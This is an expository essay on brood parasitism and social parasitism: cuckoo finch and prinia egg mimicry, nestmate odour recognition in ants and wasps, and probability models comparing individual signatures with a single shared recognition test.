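Anything that changed the old eggs of both species would also make them look more alike. The most obvious such change is fading, which mainly affects blue-green colours. The collector kept his eggs in a lightproof cabinet, and emptying an egg of its contents did not noticeably change its colour. Spottiswoode and Stevens argue that fading can't explain the new colours. Their argument is convincing for the finches' change from red to blue, since a faded blue egg should look white rather than red. It is less convincing for the increase in olive prinia eggs, because an olive egg that lost some of its blue-green pigment might look redder.

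Pursuit explains the colour results better than drift does, because the two species' eggs changed in similar ways and eggs from the same period matched best. The pattern results don't clearly favour either explanation. Birds from elsewhere could also have brought new egg types, and there was no unparasitised population for comparison.

Prinia eggs were more varied in colour than finch eggs in both periods, and finch eggs matched prinia eggs less closely in the recent sample than in the old one. The two species may be partway through a cycle, as Takasu's models allow. But *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* points out that such models can also lead to a settled match, a settled mismatch or a stable set of egg types. Two samples taken a few decades apart aren't enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

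Spottiswoode and Stevens plotted the egg colours of both species and found a gap in the middle where no eggs fell, which may be a trace of an earlier stage. They speculate that egg colours have been spreading outwards as prinias escape and finches follow. If finches with average-coloured eggs become rare enough, prinias could gain by evolving back towards those colours.

### Why the copies stay imperfect

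A mimic's eggs can evolve quickly towards its host's eggs without matching them any better if the host's eggs are evolving away. Suppose prinia eggs have 60 markings and finch eggs have 40. If both numbers rise by a fifth, they become 72 and 48, and prinia eggs still have one and a half times as many. Finch eggs now resemble the old prinia eggs more closely, but are no better a match for the current ones. Since prinias respond to relative differences, they should be able to tell the two kinds of egg apart as easily as before.

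In chase-away evolution, mimics evolve to match their hosts while hosts evolve to stay ahead. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (2023) looked for this in photographs of 414 prinia and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. It used the measure of pattern complexity researchers had developed from the eggs that prinias rejected. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, so both species should evolve more complex patterns, the finches to match the prinias and the prinias to stay ahead.

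The study estimated that complexity rose by 0.5% a year (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.9%), with no clear difference between the species. The average difference in complexity between a finch egg and a prinia egg was 0.46 on a logarithmic scale before 2003 and 0.42 after 2011, not a significant change. A statistical classifier using complexity alone identified the species of 72% of the old eggs and 70% of the recent ones. The researchers concluded that both species had evolved at a similar rate, so mimicry had not detectably improved.

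The evidence for an increase is stronger for the finches than for the prinias. The 0.5% a year is the statistical model's estimate for finches, and its estimate for prinias is about 0.1%. Over 50 years, these rates add up to about 28% for finches and 5% for prinias. Comparing the old and recent eggs as two groups gives increases of 16% for finches and about 6% for prinias. The difference between the species could be due to chance, and so could the whole increase in prinias.

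Comparing random pairs could also miss a real improvement in mimicry. Eggs vary so much within each species that most of the difference between random finch and prinia eggs would remain even if the two averages were identical. The data fit both chase-away evolution and finches slowly catching up with prinias that have hardly changed. The old sample included only 34 finch eggs, too few to show which explanation is right.

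Some other explanations seem unlikely. The main predators of prinia eggs at Choma are snakes, which rely mostly on smell and infrared. A warming climate should favour fewer markings, because dark markings absorb heat. Fading should, if anything, have made faint markings on the old eggs easier to detect, which would hide an increase in complexity.

Finch egg patterns may also be simpler because they began to evolve more recently. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* points out that the finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, while the prinia's relatives lay patterned ones. Maternal inheritance could also have slowed the evolution of finch patterns. Both explanations would account for imperfect mimicry even if prinia eggs had stayed the same, and both predict that the gap will eventually narrow.

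### Several foreign eggs in one nest

A finch can also benefit from making it harder for the prinia to decide which eggs are foreign. Stevens and colleagues reasoned that laying repeatedly in one nest should do this no matter how the host recognises foreign eggs. If a prinia has three eggs and a finch removes one of them each time she lays, the nest holds two finch eggs and one prinia egg after the second visit, so the prinia's own egg is the odd one out.

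Prinias become more lenient as foreign eggs fill the nest, even though they seem to have a template of their own eggs. This may be because they combine the template with what they see in the nest. Suppose the prinia's own eggs and her template have a value of 0 for some trait, and the finch's eggs have a value of 1. The prinia compares each egg with the midpoint between her template and the average egg in the nest, and rejects any that differs by more than 0.75. With one finch egg among three, the midpoint is 0.17, so the finch egg differs by 0.83 and she rejects it. With two, the midpoint rises to 0.33 even though her template is unchanged, so each finch egg differs by only 0.67 and she keeps both.

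She may also have good reason to hesitate. If two of the three eggs in her nest look foreign, throwing both out leaves her with one, and she would lose most of her own brood if her template were wrong.

A second finch egg in the same nest has to match the same signature as the first, unlike an egg laid in a new nest. Dixit and colleagues estimated that prinias accept 34.7% of finch eggs, so if a finch laid two eggs in separate nests, prinias would accept about 0.7 of them on average. Laying both in one nest does better only if the prinia becomes more likely to keep each egg and the nest can support two finch chicks. If only one chick could survive, the chance that the prinia keeps at least one egg would have to rise to about 70% to match laying in separate nests. However, laying twice in one nest would save the finch from searching for another.

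Cuckoo finches sometimes share a nest. In the 2022 genetic study, some nests held up to three finch eggs or chicks. The experiments on prinias show that sharing a nest can help finches get their eggs accepted by the host, but the habit could have evolved for another reason, such as a shortage of nests at the right stage.

### Do cuckoo finches choose matching nests?

The evidence from Choma suggests that finches do not choose nests where their eggs match, although they would gain much more by doing so. Spottiswoode and colleagues describe them as laying haphazardly within their host species, without regard to how individual eggs look, and finch eggs are often found among prinia eggs that look very different. A finch could not use location as a guide either, because in the recent sample Spottiswoode and Stevens found that neighbouring prinias' eggs were no more alike in colour or pattern than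 those of prinias further apart.

Antonov and colleagues point out that parasites have more to gain from choosing nests as host eggs become more varied. The Daurian redstart experiment shows that some cuckoos are selective. Critics suggested that redstarts with pink eggs had removed cuckoo eggs before the researchers saw them, which would make cuckoos seem to prefer blue clutches. In reply, Zhang and colleagues counted only eggs in the spare nests, which had no owners to remove them. Cuckoos had laid in 11 spare nests with blue eggs and one with pink. The researchers also filmed cuckoo visits at two groups of nests, and both times the female checked more than one nest. One female then laid in a nest with pink eggs, so the preference is not absolute.

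Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing which nest to lay in is most worthwhile when host eggs differ clearly, nests are plentiful and hosts don't attack. Prinias are abundant at Choma and their eggs are varied, but they mob cuckoo finches, and seeing one makes them more likely to reject a foreign egg. Their nests are also enclosed, so a finch would have to get close to compare the eggs with her own.

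Continuous variation makes the task harder still. Cuckoos that parasitise redstarts can do well with a simple preference for blue eggs. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* notes that where eggs vary continuously, a parasite would need to know her own egg and recognise fairly small differences from it. Cuckoo finches might still benefit from a cruder method, in which the W chromosome also carried a preference for nests with blue eggs in the blue line and red eggs in the red line. Daughters would then inherit an egg colour and a matching preference together. There is no sign that this has happened.

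If cuckoo finches started choosing nests whose eggs matched their own, prinias would lose much of their protection. In the earlier example with one continuous trait, a finch that lays in a random nest has a 28% chance of her egg being accepted. If she could inspect three random nests and pick the closest match, her chance would rise to about 60%. With ten nests, it would be about 90%.

Selective laying would also change which prinias were safe. Suppose that finches lay in a share P of prinia nests, and that a share p of prinias and a share q of finches lay a certain type of egg. If hosts accept only their own type, a prinia of that type loses her brood with probability

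Pq if finches lay at random, or Pq/p if every finch finds a matching nest.

If six egg types were equally common and finches parasitised a fifth of nests, prinias would lose 3.3% of their broods if finches laid at random and 20% if finches always laid in matching nests. The difference can be larger for rare eggs. If 2% of prinias lay a type that 4% of finches copy, each of those prinias has a 0.8% chance of losing her brood when finches lay at random, but a 40% chance if they can find matching nests. Rare eggs would then be safe only if few finches copied them relative to the number of prinias that laid them. Prinias with olive eggs would still be safe, since no known finch copies them.

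## Do insect colonies use distinctive odours in the same way?

Some ants and wasps live off the care of other species, as cuckoo finches do. Many of these insects can improve their disguise once they are inside the colony, whereas a cuckoo finch can't alter her egg after she has seen the nest it will lie in. Biologists call the insects social parasites because they exploit the work of a whole colony. About 230 of the roughly 12,500 described ant species are social parasites (Jongepier, 2015, *Inter- and Intraspecific Variation in the Host Defence Portfolios of Temnothorax Ants*).

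Slave-making ants, which some biologists call kidnapper ants, are especially destructive. A young slave-maker queen enters a host nest, kills or drives out the host queen, and takes over the colony's brood or workers. Her daughters then raid other host colonies nearby for more brood. The stolen ants grow up in the slave-makers' nest and gather food, nurse the slave-makers' young and even join raids. A captured worker can do almost nothing for her own family, so a host colony benefits mainly from recognising the attackers before they get in.

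### How ants recognise nestmates

An ant's distinctive odour comes mostly from a blend of cuticular hydrocarbons, waxy molecules that coat the body and keep it from drying out. Nestmates have similar blends partly because they are related and partly because they groom and feed one another, which spreads the compounds around the colony. Young workers learn the colony's odour soon after they emerge as adults, and they tend to attack ants whose odour differs too much from the one they learned.

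A colony's signature lies mostly in the proportions of the compounds in its blend. Lorenzi (2021), in *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*, explains that species usually differ in which compounds they carry, while colonies of one species differ in the proportions of the same compounds. Suppose one colony's blend is 50% compound A, 30% B and 20% C, while its neighbour's is 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. An intruder that carries compound D would smell foreign to both colonies, but one that carries only A, B and C could match one colony and not the other.

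The best experimental evidence that ants use these compounds comes from Argentine ants. Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009), in *The scent of supercolonies*, made seven of the ants' hydrocarbons in the laboratory and coated live workers with a mixture of these and hydrocarbons from the workers' own colony. Nestmates attacked these workers more often than workers coated only with the colony's own hydrocarbons. Nestmates didn't react to an added straight-chain hydrocarbon that Argentine ants lack, so novelty alone didn't provoke them. Reactions to the same compound differed between colonies, as one would expect if each colony had its own template.

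### What the signature hypothesis predicts

If social parasites select for distinctive colony odours, host colonies should differ more from one another in odour where parasites are common. They might use more recognition compounds, or the proportions of those compounds might vary more between colonies. Odours within each colony should not become more varied, because that would make nestmates harder to recognise.

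Slave-makers could favour unusual odours in host colonies even if they didn't mimic their hosts. Unlike cuckoo finches, they can bring helpers, in the form of slaves that join their raids. These slaves often come from other colonies of the same host species, so they may smell much like the ants they are attacking. Jongepier suggests that a colony with an unusual odour can tell the slaves from its own workers more easily.

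Martin, Helanterä and Drijfhout (2010) tested the hypothesis in *Is parasite pressure a driver of chemical cue diversity in ants?* They studied *Formica fusca*, a common European ant that many parasitic species exploit, and compared two populations in Finland, where parasites are common, with two in Britain, where parasites are rare or absent. They measured the diversity of a group of branched hydrocarbons that the species seems to use for recognition, and tested how well the ants recognised nestmates and eggs.

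The Finnish ants had more diverse recognition compounds. The British ants could still recognise other species but were poor at telling their own colony from others of their species, according to a news report, *Parasite ants stimulate chemical production in host ants*. Both results fit the signature hypothesis. The report adds that the researchers had ruled out genetic diversity as an explanation, although Martin cautioned that they hadn't conclusively shown the ants use these compounds to recognise nestmates.

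The small number of populations is a bigger problem. Both parasitised populations were in one country and both unparasitised ones in another, so any other difference between Finland and Britain that affects ant odours could produce the same result.

### Acorn ants with and without slave-makers

Jongepier and Foitzik (2016), in *Ant recognition cue diversity is higher in the presence of slavemaker ants*, used a better sample, with nine populations of *Temnothorax longispinosus*, a small ant of North American forests that nests in hollow acorns and sticks. Six of the populations lived alongside a slave-making ant, *Temnothorax americanus* (then called *Protomognathus americanus*). At each of the other three sites, the researchers found no slave-makers among more than 100 colonies.

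The researchers kept the colonies on the same diet and at the same temperature for three months, then measured the hydrocarbons on 1,073 workers from 110 colonies. The ants carried 31 hydrocarbons or groups of hydrocarbons, and nobody knew which ones they used for recognition. The researchers put about 800 of the workers, one at a time, in a small arena with a freshly killed ant from another colony in the same population, and recorded how aggressive each worker was. They looked for the set of compounds that best linked aggression to the difference between colonies' odours.

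They measured how alike two odours were with the Bray–Curtis similarity:

2 × (sum of the smaller amount of each compound) / (total of both blends)

For the two example colonies above, the smaller amounts are 30% of A, 30% of B and 20% of C, so the similarity is 2 × 80 / 200, or 80%.

Similarity across all 31 compounds did not predict aggression (p = 0.65). The researchers then removed compounds one by one, as long as this strengthened the relationship. Nine compounds contributed to the relationship on two measures of aggression, and three accounted for most of the effect. All nine were branched. None of the straight-chain hydrocarbons, which are better at waterproofing, was among the nine.

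Using these nine compounds, Jongepier and Foitzik found that colonies differed more from one another in the populations with slave-makers (p = 0.004). Nestmates were about equally alike in both groups of populations (p = 0.29). Caves and colleagues found a similar pattern in birds, where hosts had more distinctive combinations of egg traits but were no more consistent than other species.

This result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the compounds. Colonies from parasitised populations are more aggressive towards other colonies of their own species. A search for compounds that differ more where ants are more aggressive could therefore favour compounds that happen to vary more in parasitised populations. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between populations, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. They also confirmed that the nine compounds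 predicted the aggression of whole colonies, but those colonies came from the same nine populations. A more convincing test would identify the compounds in one set of populations and compare their diversity in another.

### Climate, queens and competition

Diet is unlikely to explain the difference in odours because all the colonies had eaten the same food for months. Climate is harder to rule out, since the three populations without slave-makers were all in the north, in Maine, New Hampshire and Quebec. Jongepier and Foitzik argue that climate should alter the odour of a whole population rather than make its colonies differ more from one another. This is a reasonable argument against a direct effect of temperature or humidity, but climate could act indirectly, for example by changing how colonies are organised.

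A later study of the same two species, *Climate and parasite pressure jointly shape traits mediating the coevolution* (Collin, Macit and colleagues, 2025), sampled ten populations in the north-eastern United States. Slave-makers were more common in warmer, drier places, and their prevalence correlated strongly with the main measure of climate (absolute value 0.78). After a year under the same laboratory conditions, the ants' recognition hydrocarbons were still linked to both climate and parasites. With so few populations and such a strong correlation, it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

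Ants in dry places need more of the straight-chain hydrocarbons that hold in water, which could leave less room for the branched ones they use for recognition. If so, colonies in the warmer, drier places where slave-makers are common should have less distinctive odours. Jongepier and Foitzik found the opposite, so this effect of climate would not explain their result.

The number of queens is a more worrying alternative explanation. Colonies in the populations without slave-makers more often had several queens. Jongepier and Foitzik reply that this should affect variation within colonies, not between them. But if workers mix their odours, a colony with two queens may end up with an average of two families' blends, and averages vary less than single values. If the queens are unrelated and contribute equally, and the blend is entirely genetic, the standard deviation between two-queen colonies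 would be 29% lower than between single-queen colonies. Mixing could also hide the extra variation within each colony. However, Jongepier and Foitzik cite studies that found little connection between genetic variation and the variability of colony odours, so the real effect may be much smaller.

Competition between colonies may not be enough to maintain diverse odours, although it could favour distinctive ones because each colony has to keep its neighbours from stealing food or brood. The populations without slave-makers had neighbours too, but their odours were less diverse. In theory, if fights are harmful and ants attack anyone with a different odour, ants with common odours get into fewer fights, so those odours spread and variety declines. Jongepier and Foitzik therefore see their result as support for theories in which some outside pressure, such as parasites, is needed to maintain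 the variety.

### Other ants and wasps

The paper wasp *Polistes biglumis*, which lives in high mountain meadows in southern Europe, had more diverse odours in parasitised populations than in a parasite-free one. Colonies in the parasitised populations also had more hydrocarbons overall and a larger share of branched ones. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but because there was only one parasite-free population, something else about that place could explain the difference.

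More varied odours inside a slave-maker nest are not evidence for signatures. Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps*, compared *Formica altipetens* workers from ten slave-maker colonies and ten free-living colonies in Arizona. The enslaved ants in each nest were more genetically and chemically diverse, probably because slave-makers raid several host colonies and bring the brood back to one nest. This variety is within a colony, where it should make recognition harder, and it can appear in a single season without evolution. The enslaved workers were also less aggressive towards strangers, perhaps because they had learned to accept a wider range of odours.

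Other studies measured aggression instead of odour diversity. In *Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?*, Delattre, Blatrix and colleagues (2012) put foreign ants into colonies of three *Temnothorax* species in France. Two of the species are hosts of the slave-maker *Myrmoxenus ravouxi*, and the third is not. One host species was studied at sites with and without the parasite, but was not clearly more aggressive towards slave-makers where the parasite was present. The non-host species was the most aggressive of the three.

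One host species bit slave-makers more than it bit other foreign ants when the researchers divided the bite rates by the chemical difference between intruder and colony. This could mean the host recognises particular compounds on the parasite. But the slave-makers smelled very much like this host, and dividing by a small difference gives a high score even if the ants bite no more often, so the result is weak evidence.

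Aggression is also an unreliable guide to recognition, because an ant that recognises a slave-maker may do better to run. Jongepier's thesis reports that acorn ants in heavily parasitised populations were less aggressive towards slave-makers and more likely to evacuate the nest. Collin and colleagues also found that ants from warmer, drier regions tended to pick up their brood and flee, although behaviour was more closely linked to climate than to parasites. A lack of aggression towards parasites therefore counts against the signature hypothesis only if researchers also show that the ants failed to recognise them.

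### Parasites that acquire the odour inside

Unlike a finch egg, a parasitic ant or wasp can grow to smell more like its host after arriving. It can pick up the colony's hydrocarbons by contact or change the ones it produces. Before invading, the parasitic wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* smells quite different from its host, *P. biglumis*. *Nest signature changes throughout colony cycle and after social parasite invasion* (Elia, Blancato and colleagues, 2017) reports that the parasite mimics the host's odour about a month after entering the nest, and that the hosts then treat it as a nestmate.

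A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a signature. Suppose that a parasite's odour first differs from the colony's by d, that hosts attack only if the difference is greater than t, and that contact removes a share r of the remaining difference each day. The parasite is safe after

ln(d/t) / −ln(1 − r)

days. If d is 1, t is 0.5 and r is 10%, this takes about seven days. If the colony's odour is twice as different from the parasite's, it takes about thirteen. A prinia with a sufficiently unusual egg can reject a finch's egg however long it stays in the nest, but an unusual colony odour only gives the hosts more time to find the intruder.

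Contact can also change the host's odour. *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves* reports an experiment on *Formica fusca* workers enslaved by *Formica sanguinea*. After the researchers kept some slaves apart from the slave-makers, the slaves' former nestmates attacked them about as often as free-living *F. fusca*. The slaves apparently needed contact with the slave-makers to keep the colony's odour.

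Slave-makers also exploit the way ants learn their template. Blatrix and Sermage (2005), in *Role of early experience in ant enslavement*, let young *Temnothorax unifasciatus* workers emerge among slave-makers. After ten days, these workers were more aggressive towards their own sisters and groomed the slave-makers more. A bird breeding for the first time can make a similar mistake because she has not yet learned her own eggs. She may do better at her next nest, but an enslaved ant may work for the parasite for the rest of her life.

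Parasites can acquire an odour by contact, so it is difficult to tell how much of their mimicry has evolved. Torres, Tonione and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic and chemical divergence among host races of a socially parasitic ant*, studied a slave-making ant in California whose colonies each exploit only one of several *Formica* species. The slave-makers' odours partly matched those of their own hosts. Their DNA also differed according to host, including DNA inherited from both parents, whereas the host races of cuckoo finches differ only in their maternal lines. The ants may therefore be evolving into host races with separate mimicry. But the researchers collected them from nests shared with their hosts, so some of the match in odour could have come from living together. Raising slave-makers without hosts, or with a different host, would help to show how much of the match has evolved.

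### Intruders with almost no odour

Some parasites avoid having to match a colony's signature by carrying very little odour, a strategy called chemical insignificance. Before she enters a host nest, a *P. atrimandibularis* female has only about 20% as much hydrocarbon as her host. Ants and wasps respond aggressively only when they can detect enough odour, and colonies tolerate newly emerged strangers, which also have little. A parasite with almost no odour can therefore try any colony, however unusual that colony's signature. A parasite's egg can't use this strategy, because even a plain white egg looks wrong in a nest of spotted ones.

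Hosts could respond by rejecting ants that lack the colony's odour, but they would then risk attacking their own young workers. Variety between colonies would not help with this. According to Collin and colleagues, earlier work found that the slave-makers of acorn ants carry fewer recognition compounds where they are common, so carrying fewer may be one response to their hosts' defences.

This disguise probably makes the parasites more likely to dry out, since hydrocarbons help insects retain water. Lorenzi filmed 45 parasitised wasp colonies and found that the parasites were less active than their hosts and rested more on the shaded side of the nest. They may do this to save water, but dominant wasps also tend to be less active, so the behaviour may have more than one cause.

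### One label for many workers

An acorn ant colony in Jongepier and Foitzik's study had about 20 workers, all with roughly the same odour. A parasite that matches one of them can probably get past the others too, whereas a finch has to match each prinia separately. An area therefore has only as many different odours as it has colonies. Introduced Argentine ants are an extreme case. Their largest colonies extend for thousands of kilometres, and workers from distant nests treat one another as nestmates, so a parasite that could match their odour could enter an enormous number of nests.

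Sharing odours also helps a colony, because grooming and feeding one another keeps nestmates' odours alike even if each worker produces a slightly different blend. A prinia has no comparable way to even out the differences between her eggs. Odour sharing may be why colonies in parasitised populations can differ more from one another without becoming less consistent within each colony.

A colony also has many guards. If each worker had a 30% chance of noticing an intruder and five workers checked her independently, at least one would notice her 83% of the time. But if each worker also had a 2% chance of mistaking a nestmate for a stranger, at least one of five would make that mistake almost 10% of the time. Workers that have all learned the same odour will often miss the same intruder, so the real benefit is probably smaller than in this calculation.

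### A label that changes

Colony odours also change over time. Elia and colleagues measured the hydrocarbons on 193 fragments of nest paper from 55 *P. biglumis* nests in the Alps through the summer of 2014. The total amount of hydrocarbon increased over the season, and so did the proportions of longer and branched molecules. Wasps learn their colony's odour from the nest, so a memory of it formed in June would gradually become out of date. The researchers conclude that wasps have to keep updating this memory.

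Parasites can also exploit the updating of odour templates. *P. atrimandibularis* females left their own hydrocarbons on the host's nest after they invaded, usually before the host's young emerged. Young wasps that learned the nest's odour while these hydrocarbons were still present could have formed a template that included the parasite's odour. A prinia is less likely to learn a finch's egg as her own if she already has a template when the finch lays.

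A changing colony odour could also help the hosts, because an odour that a parasite picked up earlier in the season might no longer match. This would protect them best if each colony's odour changed in its own way. But the main changes that Elia and colleagues found were common to many nests, so a parasite could follow them without knowing the odour of any particular colony. A parasite already living in the nest could also update its odour through contact, as the colony's own members do.

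## When do individual signatures beat one shared test?

Suppose half the hosts in a population lay blue eggs and half lay white, and their parasites do the same. If all the hosts follow one rule, such as accepting only blue eggs, they accept half the parasite eggs and throw out half their own. If each host accepts only eggs of her own colour, hosts still accept half the parasite eggs but throw out none of their own.

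A shared test is one criterion that every defender applies, such as the blue-egg rule. In a private check, such as accepting only eggs of one's own colour, each defender uses its own reference, which the mimic has not seen when it prepares its disguise. Suppose parasites lay in a fifth of nests and a host that accepts a parasite egg loses her brood. Then 90% of host eggs survive under the private check and 45% under the shared test, which is worse than the 80% that would survive if hosts accepted every egg.

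### Why no shared test can work here

A more sophisticated shared test wouldn't help. Any such test sorts all possible eggs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If hosts and parasites lay the same mix of eggs, acceptable eggs make up the same share, a, of each. Hosts then accept a share a of the parasite eggs and reject a share 1 − a of their own, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. If parasites lay in a share P of nests, the share of host eggs that survive is

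a(1 − Pa)

If P is at most one half, this is largest when a = 1, so hosts that could use only shared tests would do best to keep every egg.

Dixit and colleagues relate this problem to signal detection theory, which describes how an observer separates a signal from noise. According to the theory, no rule can tell two identical distributions apart better than chance. A private check can do better because it compares each egg with the host's template, which is related to her own eggs but not to the egg of a parasite that lays at random. In the example, a host's own egg always matches her template in colour and a parasite's egg matches it half the time, even though the two populations look the same.

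The evidence that an egg is the host's own can be written as a product:

own/parasite = (own/host) × (host/parasite)

Here "own" is how often this female lays eggs like the one in question, "host" is how often hosts in general do, and "parasite" is how often parasites do. A shared test can use only the ratio host/parasite, which is the same for every host. A host needs a template to use own/host as well. If hosts and parasites lay the same mix of eggs, host/parasite equals 1 for every egg and a shared test can't tell them apart. A template adds nothing if every host lays the same mix of eggs, because own/host then equals 1.

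Both ratios can matter in the same population. Vinous-throated parrotbills in Korea lay blue or white eggs, but biologists have found only blue cuckoo eggs in their nests, according to *Coevolution in Action*. A parrotbill that lays white eggs can safely reject every blue one, but colour doesn't help a parrotbill that lays blue eggs, because the two ratios cancel out. A shared rule against blue eggs would stop all the cuckoos, but it would also make every female that lays blue eggs throw out her own clutch.

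### When one shared test is better

If every mimic lacks a trait that all hosts have, a single test for that trait stops every mimic and never rejects a host's own egg, so checking individual signatures can't make fewer errors. With the shared test, hosts also don't need to lay eggs that differ from other hosts' eggs or keep their own eggs alike. A first-time breeder could inherit the rule and use it before she has seen any of her own eggs.

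One shared test might be enough for village weavers on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. The shiny cowbird, a brood parasite, reached the island in the 1970s, according to *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008). Its eggs are white with spots, and *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism* (Lahti 2006) describes them as far different from any weaver egg on Hispaniola. A weaver there could reject white, spotted eggs without knowing what her own look like. In Africa, where many village weavers lay off-white eggs, the same rule could lead them to reject their own.

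A shared test works only until a mimic can pass it. The first parasite to lay eggs with the right trait would fool every host, whereas a perfect copy of one of six equally common egg types still fails in five nests out of six. A shared test therefore needs a trait that all the hosts have and, ideally, that mimics can't produce. No known cuckoo finch lays olive eggs, but most prinias don't either, so prinias couldn't use olive as a shared test.

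Many mimics differ from their hosts on average but overlap with them. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a trait has a standard deviation of 1 in both hosts and parasites, and that each host female's own eggs vary around her template with a standard deviation of 0.2. The private check rejects any egg that differs from her template by more than 0.5. The shared test rejects any egg beyond a fixed cut-off on the parasites' side of the scale. Both reject about 1% of the hosts' own eggs.

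| Gap between host and parasite averages | Parasite eggs accepted, shared test | Parasite eggs accepted, private check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 22% |
| 2 | 61% | 11% |
| 3 | 24% | 3% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | less than 0.1% |

Hosts using the private check accept fewer parasite eggs throughout this range, but the advantage almost disappears once the gap is large. With a gap of 5 and a fifth of nests parasitised, hosts using the shared test would lose fewer than one brood in a thousand to parasites. Preventing those losses alone would hardly justify maintaining varied eggs and an accurate template.

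### What private checks depend on

Individual signatures work only if the mimic has to commit to its disguise before it encounters its target. A cuckoo finch does, because she can't alter her egg to match the eggs in a particular nest. If a mimic can copy its target after arriving, as some parasitic wasps do when they acquire a colony's odour, variety among the defenders only delays it. The defenders then need to catch the mimic before it has copied them, or check for something it can't acquire.

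Individual signatures also need the mimic to be unable to choose its target. With six equally common egg types, a parasite that could compare nests and recognise her own type of egg would find a match after inspecting six nests on average. Every egg she laid would then be safe from rejection, and the variety would only make her search longer.

The defender's template has to be reliable too, and how reliable depends on how common mimics are. Let A be the chance that a host accepts a parasite egg and R the chance that she rejects any one of her own. Checking eggs is better than accepting all of them only if

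R < P(1 − A) / (1 − PA)

With six equally common types, type A makes up one sixth of the total. If parasites lay in one nest in five, a host can reject up to 17% of her own eggs and still do better than if she stopped checking. If they lay in only one nest in fifty, the limit is 1.7%. A rough template can therefore be useful where parasites are common and harmful where they are rare.

Village weavers may have a less reliable template of their own eggs early in a nesting attempt. In Lahti's experiments, females that had finished laying rejected 139 of 273 foreign eggs (51%), while those that laid at least one more egg during the test rejected 26 of 81 (32%). Earlier work on this species found that having one of her own eggs in the nest for comparison made no difference to a female's response, which suggests she relies on memory. Her memory may be incomplete until she has seen the whole clutch,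 but she may also have another reason to be less strict while she is still laying.

The traits that vary should also be largely independent of each other. Otherwise, as Caves and colleagues point out, a single parasite egg may match a larger share of host eggs.

Prinias and cisticolas meet this condition fairly well. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared pairs drawn from eight measures of colour, brightness and pattern. In the typical pair, one measure explained only about 2% of the variation in the other for prinias and 1% for red-faced cisticolas.

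Spotting in village weavers is a less favourable case. Lahti compared foreign eggs with the hosts' own on spot density, size, colour and arrangement, and found that these measures were strongly correlated (0.69 to 0.76). Once his statistical model included density, the other three did not detectably improve its predictions of which eggs the birds rejected. A parasite that matched a weaver's spot density would probably match most of her other spotting too. Brightness and hue did provide separate information, and according to Lahti's model, weavers make fewer errors of both kinds by using the two together than by using either alone.

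### Repeated attempts

Even if all these conditions hold, a mimic that makes enough attempts will probably succeed. If there are n equally common types and a mimic tries k defenders chosen independently, the chance that it fools at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With six types, each attempt by the mimic fails with probability 5/6. Four attempts all fail with probability (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, so the mimic succeeds at least once about 52% of the time.

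| Equally common types | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 17% | 52% | 84% | 97% |
| 20 | 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |

An African cuckoo that lays 20 eggs in different drongo nests has about a 73% chance of having at least one accepted, even at the estimated 93.7% rejection rate.

The formula doesn't apply to repeated attempts on the same defender. If a parasite with a fixed egg type keeps returning to one host, and the host always applies the same rule, the later eggs fail for the same reason as the first. Her chance of success stays at 17% however often she tries. (Real prinias become more lenient when a finch lays several eggs in one nest, so repeated laying can still help.)

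A mimic that can change its disguise and remember its failures does much better. If it tries a different type each time, it has a 67% chance of fooling the same defender within four attempts and is certain to succeed by the sixth. The defender could prevent this by changing her signature between attempts, but only if she could also update her template.

How quickly the mimic succeeds also depends on what it learns from each failure. Suppose a signature has three independent traits with ten possible values each, giving 1,000 combinations. If the mimic learns only that it has failed, it needs about 500 attempts on average to find the right combination. If it also learns which traits were wrong, it can work on all three at once and needs no more than ten attempts.

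Cuckoo finches can't exploit this kind of information, because their eggs change only over generations, which gives prinias time to change too.

### Low average losses or no losses at all

How reliable a defence must be depends on how much harm one failure does. With six equal types and a fifth of nests parasitised, a prinia loses about one brood in thirty to cuckoo finches. She can nest again, and selection will favour her defence if she leaves more young on average than other females. A defender that can't survive a single failure needs far more variety. To keep the chance that any of k independent attempts succeeds below a small level r, the defending population needs about k/r equally common types. Limiting the risk to 1% takes about 400 types for four attempts and about 100,000 for a thousand.

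For a group of defenders, it also matters whether they fail separately or together. Suppose a mimic tries the same disguise once on each of 100 defenders and has a 1% chance of fooling each. If they all use the same test, there is a 99% chance that it fools nobody and a 1% chance that it fools everybody. If they use independent private checks, it still fools one defender on average, but the chance that it fools at least one rises to 63%.

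Private checks are therefore better for a group, such as a population of prinias, that can absorb scattered losses but couldn't survive losing every member at once. But if the 100 defenders were guarding separate entrances to the same nest, and one breach was enough to destroy it, the shared test would be better by the same calculation. This holds only if the mimic is limited to one disguise. If it could keep trying new ones, it would eventually find one that passed the shared test at every entrance.

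### Weavers without cuckoos

Maintaining variety can also have disadvantages, as the history of the village weaver suggests. People took weavers from West Africa to Hispaniola more than two centuries ago, and from southern Africa to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has the diederik cuckoo or any other parasite that mimics weaver eggs. Lahti (2005), in *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism*, used these two introductions to measure how much egg signatures declined afterwards.

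Lahti estimates that it took about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola for different females' eggs to become more alike and for each female's own eggs to vary more. The changes were greater on Hispaniola, where the weavers had lived longer without cuckoos.

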